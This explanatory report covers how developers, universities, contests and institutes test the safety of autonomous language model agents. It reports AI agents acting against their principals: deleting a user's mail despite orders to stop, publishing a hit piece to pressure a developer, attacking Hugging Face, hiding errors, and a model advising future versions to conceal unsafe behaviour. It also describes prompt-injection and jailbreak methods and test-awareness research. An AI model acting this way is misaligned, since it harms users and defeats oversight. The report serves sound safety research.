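# How companies and academic groups jointly test the safety of autonomous language model agents

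## What is tested, and who takes part

An autonomous language model agent (hereafter "agent") is a language model connected to tools and memory that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal without approval for each one. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an agent does harm, through misuse, attack, error or its own choices. Companies and outside researchers often run these tests together because the companies have the models, the internal systems and much of the money, while universities and independent evaluators contribute test design, people and some independence from the product. The subject is new. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) counted more than twice as many papers mentioning AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

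Some AI assistants can read a person's email, send and delete messages, and pay bills. A chatbot usually does harm only when somebody acts on what it writes, but an assistant like this can send a medical letter to a stranger or pay a forged invoice in one wrong step. Whether it does so depends on both the language model and people's decisions about which tools the assistant can use, which actions need the owner's consent, and how the software stores the owner's instructions.

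For weeks, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a small trial inbox, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she then gave it her real inbox, and it deleted or archived hundreds of messages while she typed orders to stop. She had to run to the computer and kill the program. She attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When the mail filled that space, the software compressed the earlier text, which included the instruction to wait, and lost some of the content. A rule in the agent's separate memory file would have survived the compression,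 so the same model with a slightly different setup might have behaved well. Testing only the model's answers to questions would have missed the fault, as weeks of trial runs on a small inbox did.

Tools can also change how readily a model does what it should refuse. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) includes results from Kumar and colleagues, who gave harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The requests succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when the model was operating a web browser. GPT-4o is long out of date, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as current, but the comparison is still useful because the same model was tested in both settings. Permissions limit the damage a model can do. For example, an assistant that isn't allowed to make payments can still leak a bank statement, but it can't empty the account.

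### What evaluators look for

The simplest failure is an agent obeying a harmful request. *AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, measures this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Among models of that time, GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the malicious requests and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. The benchmark also scores how well an agent carries out the harmful task, which matters because an agent that does it badly is less dangerous. After a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on the harmful tasks it accepted as on harmless ones.

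In a third-party attack, someone tries to manipulate an agent that is working for an honest user. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. To attack the email assistant this way, someone only needs to send a message. Companies and academics now run large competitions to find such attacks.

An assistant can make damaging mistakes even when nobody intends harm, as in the case of Yue's inbox. In more ordinary cases, the user asks the assistant to write to "Anna" when the address book lists two Annas, or to post a file of prepared messages, one of which contains a password.

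An agent may also choose a harmful action itself, when nobody has asked for harm or attacked it. These cases are the hardest to establish from outside. Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, reported that an agent had published a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to a shared software project. Free Malaysia Today reported that a person claiming to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects, but that person is anonymous and the claim is hard to check. A much better documented case came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated, published its findings and gave outside researchers access to information about the attack. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that nothing obliged the company to publish that much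 detail.

### What a test consists of

In a test of the email assistant, the task might be to pay this month's electricity bill. The test environment is a simulated mailbox and a simulated bank, so a failure does no real harm. The agent software gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to the mailbox and the bank, and returns the results. The trigger is a planted email with hidden text telling the agent to transfer money to a stranger. Testers would instead use a malicious instruction from the user to test whether the agent obeys harmful requests, or a missing detail to test for mistakes. They score the test by checking the bank's ledger afterwards.

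When testers judge whether an agent has completed a task, the final state of its environment counts for more than its closing message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this final state the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls. An agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the agent software together. A score therefore applies to that pair and may not carry over when a customer uses the same model in different software.

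An agent's results vary from run to run, so running each task once reveals little about its reliability. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). By the same calculation, even an assistant that handles mail safely in 99 runs out of 100 has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without an incident, if the runs are independent.

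*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run jointly by government institutes, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. The tasks covered malicious requests, injected instructions and harmless but underspecified requests. They did not cover harm that an agent starts by itself, which is harder to script because the test has to offer an opportunity for harm without suggesting it. Scoring relied on the judgement of human annotators, who marked each run as a pass or a fail. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller about 23%, whereas the best results in the institutes' earlier exercise with ordinary conversation had reached about 99%.

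The two exercises behind that gap used different models and tasks, and Seah and colleagues call the comparison only directional. The marking rules also widen the gap. An agent failed the underspecified tasks if it could not work its tools, and failed the injection tasks if it refused the harmless request, so a low pass rate can reflect incompetence or excessive caution as well as unsafe behaviour. When the institutes tried language models as judges, the models disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who works on evaluation, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance to the final result.

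### Who takes part

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and have access to their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the unreleased versions and the computing power. They are not independent of the result, and they often lack a clear view of what their customers build with the models.

Companies that build agent products, such as HubSpot and Perplexity, control the agent software, the tools and the default permissions. Most of them rent the model from a developer and cannot inspect how it works. Their customers may also set up the agent in ways the companies never see.

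Industry research labs are research groups inside companies. They have the engineers, computing and time to publish new methods. For example, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab at Scale AI developed BrowserART, the browser test that produced the GPT-4o figures above. However, these labs are not independent of their parent companies' business.

Evaluation companies such as Gray Swan have specialised staff and can run the same attacks against many firms' models. Their income may come from the firms they test, which also decide what access to give them.

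Academic groups bring expertise in measurement and are largely free to choose their questions and publish the answers. They rarely have a developer's computing budget, and they rarely get early access to a model unless a company grants it.

Non-profit evaluators have rare technical skill and no product to sell, but they lack time and bargaining power. Two examples are METR, which tests what models can do autonomously, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release but gave it four, NPR reported. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to a voluntary standard in the field.

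Government institutes have a public mandate and can pool staff and languages across borders, as the joint exercise did. They have no general legal power to make a company submit to outside testing. Their own facilities also take money and time to build, as Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* pointed out when the firm was offering itself to the American institute as the alternative.

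The categories overlap. Scale AI has a research lab and also sells testing. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. By one estimate that NPR quotes, the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, so people who know enough to test a developer's agents have often worked with that developer or know someone who does.

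Insiders and outsiders differ most in their access to what surrounds the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Outside testers have often received only the final version, shortly before release, and Apollo notes that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to work inside companies as an evaluator, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but the example is still strong because a test of the finished model cannot catch an incident that has already happened.

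### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index, which a group from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions published in February 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out how much of this testing the public can see. Staufer and colleagues used language models to help find 95 candidate products, checked them against existing lists, and cut them to 30. Each product had to meet four conditions of agency: work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment, and cope with loosely specified tasks. It also had to be significant, which meant having heavy public interest, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer already prominent in AI safety commitments or transparency rankings. And it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and general in purpose. The final 30 were 12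 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They ran no safety tests themselves. Each author handled certain fields across all the agents, which keeps each field consistent, and another annotator reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

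The authors found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They list documented third-party testing for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Developers of business platforms disclosed the least, with two thirds of their safety fields empty, and tended to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, names a firm that tried to break into its product but gives no method or results.

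The counts involve some judgement in borderline cases. The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes an outside test, a Gray Swan benchmark for attacks on agents. But the result appears in a model's system card, and Claude Code is not among the three agents on the authors' list.

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" in a field when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed an absence, so the developers of those 25 agents may have tested them thoroughly without publishing the results. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin. They stopped on 31 December 2025, and some of the gaps may have closed since. A full record also doesn't mean that a product is safe. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and its field for known incidents lists its use in a cyber-espionage campaign.

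The figures show that a business choosing among these products at the end of 2025 would have found no published safety results for most of them. The authors infer that voluntary reporting is not enough. That is reasonable, but a count of documents cannot distinguish companies that did not test from companies that tested and did not publish the results, and the two problems need different remedies.

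## Forms of partnership: grants, fellowships, shared appointments and joint programmes

To test agents together, a company and an outside researcher have to agree on who chooses the question, who pays, who employs the researcher, what the researcher must deliver and who can end the work. These terms determine how much the researcher can find out. Some companies pay individual researchers for a few months, some run contests between universities, and some sign agreements with institutes.

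### Fellowships

A fellowship pays an outside researcher for a few months and supplies a mentor. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, support with computing costs and regular advice from OpenAI staff. OpenAI did not give amounts for the stipend or computing support in the announcement. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Each fellow has to produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

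The priority areas OpenAI chose for its Safety Fellowship include safety evaluation, severe misuse and the oversight of agents, but the company did not explain how a fellow and a mentor settle on a project. Fellows get credits for the API, the programming interface that paying customers use, but no access to internal systems. They can therefore attack a released model but can't check whether OpenAI's monitoring covers the agents at work inside the company, the kind of question Apollo Research wants embedded assessors to answer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* points out that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use the findings in its product decisions. The announced terms don't require the company to act on a fellow's results.

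Anthropic has already run several rounds of its own fellowship and gives more detail about funding. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for students, fellows work full time for four months on $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing. They go through project selection and mentor matching, and their projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities. Most of the work uses open-source models and public APIs, so these fellows also test from outside.

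Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper. In an earlier listing, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. The Chicago notice gives the same figure for one earlier cohort, so it may not hold for the whole programme. Anthropic also reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time to work on AI safety, so the fellowship is a way to recruit staff as well as fund research. The next cohort should start in January 2027, with separate tracks for areas including safety, security and reinforcement learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

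At MATS, a research and training non-profit, fellows can work with a developer's staff without taking the developer's stipend. Its next fellowship runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent groups such as Redwood Research. MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic's weekly rate comes to about $16,700 a month. The MATS computing budget for technical projects is up to $16,000 a month, close to Anthropic's. MATS describes each track's research agenda and mentors in advance, so applicants know roughly what they will work on.

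Researchers can do some serious work on agents using only public interfaces. For *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), fellows from MATS and the Anthropic programme collected 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They then had agents attack simulated copies. The agents built exploits worth $4.6 million in total for contracts that attackers had hit after the models' training data ended. The fellows needed only a customer's access because they were testing what a customer could make an agent do. They would have needed more access to study how a developer supervises its own agents.

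### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

In a sponsored contest, a company sets one problem for many universities. Amazon selected ten university teams for the first Nova AI Challenge, which began in January 2025, and paid them to attack and defend AI coding assistants. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who work at Amazon, describe the design in detail in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

Amazon's earlier university contests had let students test experimental chatbots on real users of Alexa, its voice assistant. Doing the same in a contest about safety would have exposed the public to unsafe answers, so Amazon replaced the users with bots. Five teams built bots that posed as users and tried to make an assistant write malicious code, write code with security holes, or explain in detail how to carry out a cyberattack. The other five built and defended the assistants.

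Amazon built a coding model with 8 billion parameters (weights) for the contest and gave it to the defenders. The attackers never saw the weights and could reach the model only through the defenders' systems. If the model had been open-source, the attackers would soon have recognised it and practised on their own copy. Defenders could retrain the model, screen its prompts and correct its answers. They could also add small extra models, up to 800 million parameters in all, but the main model had to generate the response. These limits stopped teams from winning by relying on a much larger model than the one Amazon wanted to study.

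Every attacker met every defender in each tournament, for a total of 25 pairings. Each pairing had 200 conversations of up to five prompts and five replies, so a tournament produced 5,000 scored conversations. Amazon shuffled the teams' identities so that nobody could prepare for a particular opponent. After the first tournament, attackers asked for a chance to explore, so Amazon added 200 unscored conversations per pairing before each scored round. Teams could not adjust their systems by hand between the unscored and scored conversations, but a bot could adapt by itself.

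Amazon scored each conversation in two steps. CodeGuru, an Amazon program that checks code without running it, first searched any Python code for flaws of at least medium severity, and a single such flaw counted as a win for the attacker. If CodeGuru found no such flaw, three cybersecurity experts from an outside vendor judged whether the assistant had helped with malicious activity, and the majority decided. With three experts per conversation, 5,000 conversations would require up to 15,000 judgements. Sahai and colleagues give the cost and time of this work as one reason for not running more conversations. A university group would struggle to pay for this work in even one tournament.

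The raw attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts, so an attacker that won 120 of 200 conversations would have a rate of 60%. Amazon reduced an attacker's score if its successful attacks all used nearly the same trick. Defenders could cheat just as easily with an assistant that refused every request, since it would never give harmful help. Amazon therefore tested how useful each assistant remained compared with the original model and cut the defender's score sharply when usefulness fell.

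The attack success rate is a poor measure of actual harm because of how attacks were scored. Checking every piece of code for malice was slow and prone to error, so Amazon had the experts judge the attacker's request instead. If the request was malicious and the assistant answered with any code, the attack counted as a success, even if the code was harmless. The rule is fair for ranking teams, since it applied to all of them, but the rates cannot be compared with those from tests that check whether an attack worked.

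The four best teams on each side met in a final in Santa Clara in June. Amazon announced in *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025) that Purdue University won among the attackers and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign among the defenders. Nova University Lisbon and the Czech Technical University in Prague came second. Each of the ten teams had received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits. Each winning team got another $250,000 for its members to share, and the runners-up got $100,000 each.

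Amazon reported that the winning attackers started with innocent prompts and introduced the malicious purpose gradually, which worked far better than a single harmful request, but its announcement gives no success rates. Rohit Prasad, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AGI group, concluded there that developers don't have to choose between safety and usefulness. Yet Amazon also wrote in the announcement that the scoring exposed "real tradeoffs in security vs. functionality", but gave no figures for their size.

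Gang Wang, who advised the Illinois team, said the contest was the team's first chance to apply its ideas to "a powerful, real-world model". Few academics get to retrain a company's model and then have teams from five other universities attack it. But Amazon built this small model for the contest, so the results are only indirect evidence about the assistants its customers use. The contest's assistants also only answered in conversation and did not use tools to carry out a project, so the 2025 round tested the safety of coding chatbots more than the safety of agents.

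The systems in the 2026 round are much closer to autonomous agents. University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* (2026), a copy of Amazon's announcement, describes systems that plan changes, write code and check the results across a whole project. Teams can now customise Amazon's own Nova models through Nova Forge, a service that provides copies of a model saved at different stages of training, so they can add their own data before training is finished. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that its team's proposal was one of hundreds. All four universities that won prizes in 2025 are among the ten competing.

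Under Amazon's published rules for 2026, a tournament has two phases. In the build phase, each coding assistant works on web applications for simulated users. The red teams supply honest users, who ask for specified features, and the rival developers supply malicious ones. Automated tests check whether the requested features work. In the validation phase, the red teams' agents search the finished applications for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Amazon scores their findings with automated tests and human reviewers. An assistant can therefore lose because of a security flaw it left in the software, even if all its messages looked harmless.

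Amazon planned a different kind of test for the September final. Human judges would use the assistants as both honest and malicious users, and attack the resulting applications by hand. They would rank the developers on ease of use, the quality of the solution and its resistance to attack. Two of those criteria concern usefulness, so the safest assistant might not win. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October 2026.

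Each $250,000 grant goes to the team's university, which may take up to 35%, or $87,500, for administration. Amazon intends the rest to support two full-time students and a month of the faculty adviser's salary. Competitors must remain full-time students, and Amazon's employees and interns cannot enter. Amazon sets the problem, and the teams choose their own methods. When selecting teams, Amazon considers the novelty of their ideas. Michael Johnston, who oversees the contest, told the teams that the company wants "innovations that engineers can actually use."

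Each team must deliver its system and a technical paper detailed enough for other researchers to repeat the work. Amazon can also demand the source code, data and algorithms. The team or its university owns the system, but Amazon receives a permanent, free licence to use and sell whatever the team develops for the contest. Amazon owns all the output that the systems generate during the contest, including the records of successful attacks, which may be the contest's most useful safety data. The students need Amazon's approval to publish any of this output.

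A team can withdraw, but its university then loses any unpaid part of the grant. Amazon can disqualify a team for breaking the rules, add new rules at its own discretion, and cancel the contest in cases such as fraud, hacking or a legal obstacle. The universities get money and a model that they could not have built, and in return they accept that Amazon can change the terms.

### Grants, pooled funds and doctoral places

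Grants usually give researchers more choice over what they study. The funder announces a topic, the applicant proposes a study, and the university still employs the researcher. Several companies can also pool their money so that the recipient does not depend on one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund at first. This arrangement weakens the link between a donor and a particular result, though the donors still share an interest in how the public sees AI.

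The initial sum would have paid for about forty Nova teams at $250,000 each. OpenAI alone now plans to spend more than $250 million on outside science through 2027, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. That includes free use of its models for 100,000 researchers and $50 million for research institutions. The money is for research done with AI, in fields from genomics to mathematics, rather than for safety testing. A researcher with a free account still needs time, a test environment and staff to study agents.

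Companies also fund individual students. Mace AI (2026), which sells tests of AI agents, is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on AI safety and agent evaluation in 2026–27, with an option to renew.

### Agreements between institutions

A company can also sign an agreement with a whole institute, and that agreement may outlast any single project or researcher. In October 2026 OpenAI announced such an agreement with NASK, a Polish national research institute. Reuters reported that OpenAI and NASK's AI Safety Research Center would explore ways to evaluate increasingly capable AI systems, find potential vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. Reuters linked the announcement to growing concern about agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

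That scope could cover anything from occasional meetings to months of tests on unreleased models. Reuters gave no budget, duration or level of model access, and did not report whether NASK could publish a damaging result without OpenAI's consent. Such details matter once testing starts. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on the number of days for testing Astra, so SecureBio could show that OpenAI had cut the testing short. Nobody outside the NASK agreement can compare what was agreed with what happened until the partners publish their terms.

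### Shared appointments and spin-outs

Some researchers work at a university and a company at the same time. Two Carnegie Mellon University professors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded Gray Swan with Andy Zou, who was a doctoral student there. Gray Swan is the evaluation company behind the attack benchmark that Anthropic ran on Claude Code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which the three wrote with other researchers in 2023, describes an automatic search for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Strings found on open models often worked on commercial ones. A method like this can be turned into a service because the same attacks are useful to every company that sells a model.

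A spin-out can hire engineers and keep a testing system running after a grant would have ended. But its clients choose much of what it tests, and a university researcher who helps to run it has two employers with different interests. Amazon avoids dual employment in its contest by requiring faculty advisers to remain full-time university employees and barring its own staff from the teams.

Kolter was already a professor and a founder of Gray Swan, a company that tests developers' models, when OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024. The next month OpenAI named him chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model over safety concerns. A committee with that power needs somebody who understands how attacks work, and few people know more about them than Kolter. But anyone who relies on a Gray Swan test of an OpenAI model should know about all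 three roles, because a university affiliation on a paper would reveal only one.

### The forms compared

The table gives the terms that the partners or news reports have made public. "Not stated" means that these sources do not give the term, though a private contract may well specify it.

| Form and example | Who chooses the question | Who pays | Who employs the researcher | What the researcher delivers | Who can end it |
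|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company fellowship: OpenAI | OpenAI sets priority areas | OpenAI | Not stated; fellows receive a stipend | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | Not stated; term ends 5 February 2027 |
| Company fellowship: Anthropic | A selection process, within Anthropic's priorities | Anthropic | Not stated; fellows receive a stipend | A public output, usually a paper | Not stated; term lasts four months |
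| Non-profit fellowship: MATS | The fellow, within the agenda of a track | MATS | Not stated; fellows receive a stipend | Research; no fixed format stated | Not stated; term lasts 12 weeks |
| Contest: Amazon Nova AI Challenge | Amazon sets the problem, teams choose the method | Amazon, through the university | The university employs the adviser; team members are its students | A working system, a paper, and code on request | A team by withdrawing; Amazon by disqualifying it or, in certain circumstances, cancelling |
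| Pooled grant: AI Safety Fund | The fund sets topics, applicants propose studies | Developers and philanthropic donors | The researcher's own institution | Depends on the grant | Depends on the grant |
| Doctoral place: Mace AI and Virginia | Not stated beyond a broad topic | Mace AI | Not stated; the student works in a university lab | Research on safety and evaluation methods | Not stated; one year, with an option to renew |
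| Institutional agreement: OpenAI and NASK | Not stated beyond a broad scope | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Spin-out: Gray Swan | Clients and the company | Mainly clients and investors | The company, in some cases alongside a university | Test results and tools | Client or company, under their contract |

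## Model access, from the public interface to company internals

Fellows, contest teams and institutes can test only what a company gives them access to. That access ranges from the public API, which any customer can use, to the company's training data, logs and staff. Asking whether an agent conceals a harmful action from its user makes these levels easier to compare. For example, the email assistant might send the money for the electricity bill to the wrong account, then tell its owner only that it has paid the bill.

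### The public API

A tester with API access sends text to the model, gets text back and supplies the rest of the test environment. In a simulated bank, for example, the tester can compare the ledger with the assistant's closing message to see whether the assistant left out a mistake.

If an assistant finishes a banking task without reporting a wrong account number, its closing message doesn't show whether it hid the error or never noticed it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which covers joint research with Apollo Research, defines a "covert action" as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. It is hard to prove from outside that an omission was deliberate, because even if the tester makes the bank return a clear warning, the assistant might still overlook it.

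A test through the public API supports a claim such as "this model, in this software, failed to report the wrong payment in 12 of 100 runs". Anyone with an account can repeat the test while the company still offers the same version of the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) compared the forms of access that outside testers get. They warn that the filters around a released product can hide what the model would otherwise do, and that limits on requests can leave too few runs for reliable statistics. Customers' tests also find problems only after the public has started using the agent.

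### Credits and higher limits

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If the assistant hides the wrong payment once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs give about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, if the runs are independent. An agent may call the model dozens of times in one run, so the cost rises quickly.

Credits like those of OpenAI's safety fellows cover some of this cost. METR has received tokens, the units of text by which companies charge, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others. OpenAI's free accounts for academics are each worth roughly $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. Axios points out that the offer doesn't include weights or training data, a central request of people who study AI itself. Extra runs reveal little about why the assistant leaves out its mistake, but they give a better estimate of how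 often it does, and another group with the same budget can check that estimate.

### Unreleased models

Some companies give outside testers access before release, while the company can still change the model. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. If a later checkpoint behaves differently from an earlier one, the training between them probably caused the change.

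Early access can also help testers plan later attacks. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

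Some questions can't be answered without access to the unreleased model. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the tests that outside researchers would run if they had unrestricted access to OpenAI. One is to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will monitor its progress closely, and see whether it still attacks. This test is simple, but it requires access to the model that carried out the attack.

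Testers often get very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, reports that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

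Readers usually have to trust the results. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, according to its *Scheming research*. Other researchers can test the released model, but they can't run the checkpoints unless OpenAI supplies them.

### Models with safeguards switched off

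Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous prompts or answers. For some tests, developers switch the classifiers off or supply a "helpful-only" version, a model without the training to refuse. If that version fails at a harmful task, the tester can be more confident that the model lacks the ability.

Suppose the ordinary assistant always discloses the wrong payment, but a version with less safety training sometimes hides it. The tester has learned that disclosure depends on that training and may disappear if someone gets around it. The tester needs to run both versions, because customers use only the ordinary one and may not see concealment as often as it occurs in the altered one. Few others can repeat the work, since a company has good reason not to give a model with weaker safeguards to everyone who wants to check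 a result.

### The chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Customers often see only a summary, but a company can give testers the raw text, called the chain of thought. An agent might write there that it sent money to the wrong account and that the user would be happier not knowing. Such a passage is far better evidence of concealment than the mistake's absence from the agent's final message.

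OpenAI and Apollo relied on this text in their joint study. They measured covert action rates of 13% for o3 and 8.7% for o4-mini. After they trained both models to reason about written rules against such actions, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. However, the models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training made these remarks more explicit. The rates may therefore have fallen partly because the models recognised that they were being tested.

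The researchers edited o3's reasoning to measure how its suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. When they removed its remarks about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard API access doesn't allow such edits. A tester who could only read the reasoning would have seen that o3 suspected a test but could not have measured the effect.

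These rates come from old models, and the written reasoning is an incomplete record. The Decoder reports that models used terms in ways outsiders could not follow, and Apollo warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Another group can repeat the reading only if the company gives it the same raw text, and repeating the editing requires even deeper access.

### Fine-tuning

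Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, lets testers check how firmly a behaviour is fixed. In the joint study, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then trained it for safety. The sabotage disappeared in ordinary use but returned under adversarial prompts. In another experiment, safety training made a model more honest, but it became more deceptive again after further training for performance alone.

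A tester could fine-tune an honest version of the email assistant solely to complete payments faster, then check whether it still reports its mistakes. The result would be evidence of how a customer's own changes might affect the assistant. It would be weaker evidence about the original assistant, because fine-tuning produces a different model. If the tester instead trained it on examples of concealment, the result would show only that it could learn to conceal.

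Outsiders can do some of this work without a partnership. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists a public fine-tuning interface at OpenAI, so another researcher could repeat a test on any model the company offered there. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, between seeing only outputs and seeing everything. They also include log-probabilities in this class. These are based on the chance a model gives to each possible next word, so a tester could use far fewer repeated runs to measure how likely the assistant was to answer "no" when asked whether anything went wrong.

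### White-box access

A tester with white-box access can see the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The tester can use activations to build a detector called a probe. To do this, the tester collects pairs of prompts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and finds the pattern of activations that distinguishes them. The probe can then check for that pattern while the agent works.

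Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that puts activations into words. Apollo Research reports that the model wrote about being in a test at a rate of 0.8%, while internal signs of test awareness appeared at 6.5%. With a related method, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned being tested. When Anthropic suppressed these internal patterns in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of bad behaviour became more common.

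For the email assistant, probes could provide the most direct evidence yet that the model registered the wrong payment while reporting no problem, even if its written reasoning didn't mention it. But the probe needs checking, since it might respond to any mention of money or error. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Anthropic's own staff did the white-box work on Mythos, and outsiders could not repeat it.

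### Training data, logs and staff

All of these tests place the agent in an artificial situation. An assessor needs the logs of real work to find out whether agents hide mistakes in it. Finding out whether training encouraged them to do so requires the training records, including the scores the model received for each attempt. If attempts with hidden mistakes scored higher than attempts with honest reports, it would be fairly clear that training was the cause.

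UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An outsider with an API account could not have seen this. Training data also helps to interpret good results. John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that only this data can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

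Outside evaluators already had some of this access before the embedded programmes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies supplied their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and private information about how they used and monitored AI. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They help assess whether the company would notice if one of its agents hid something, which tests of the assistant alone cannot do.

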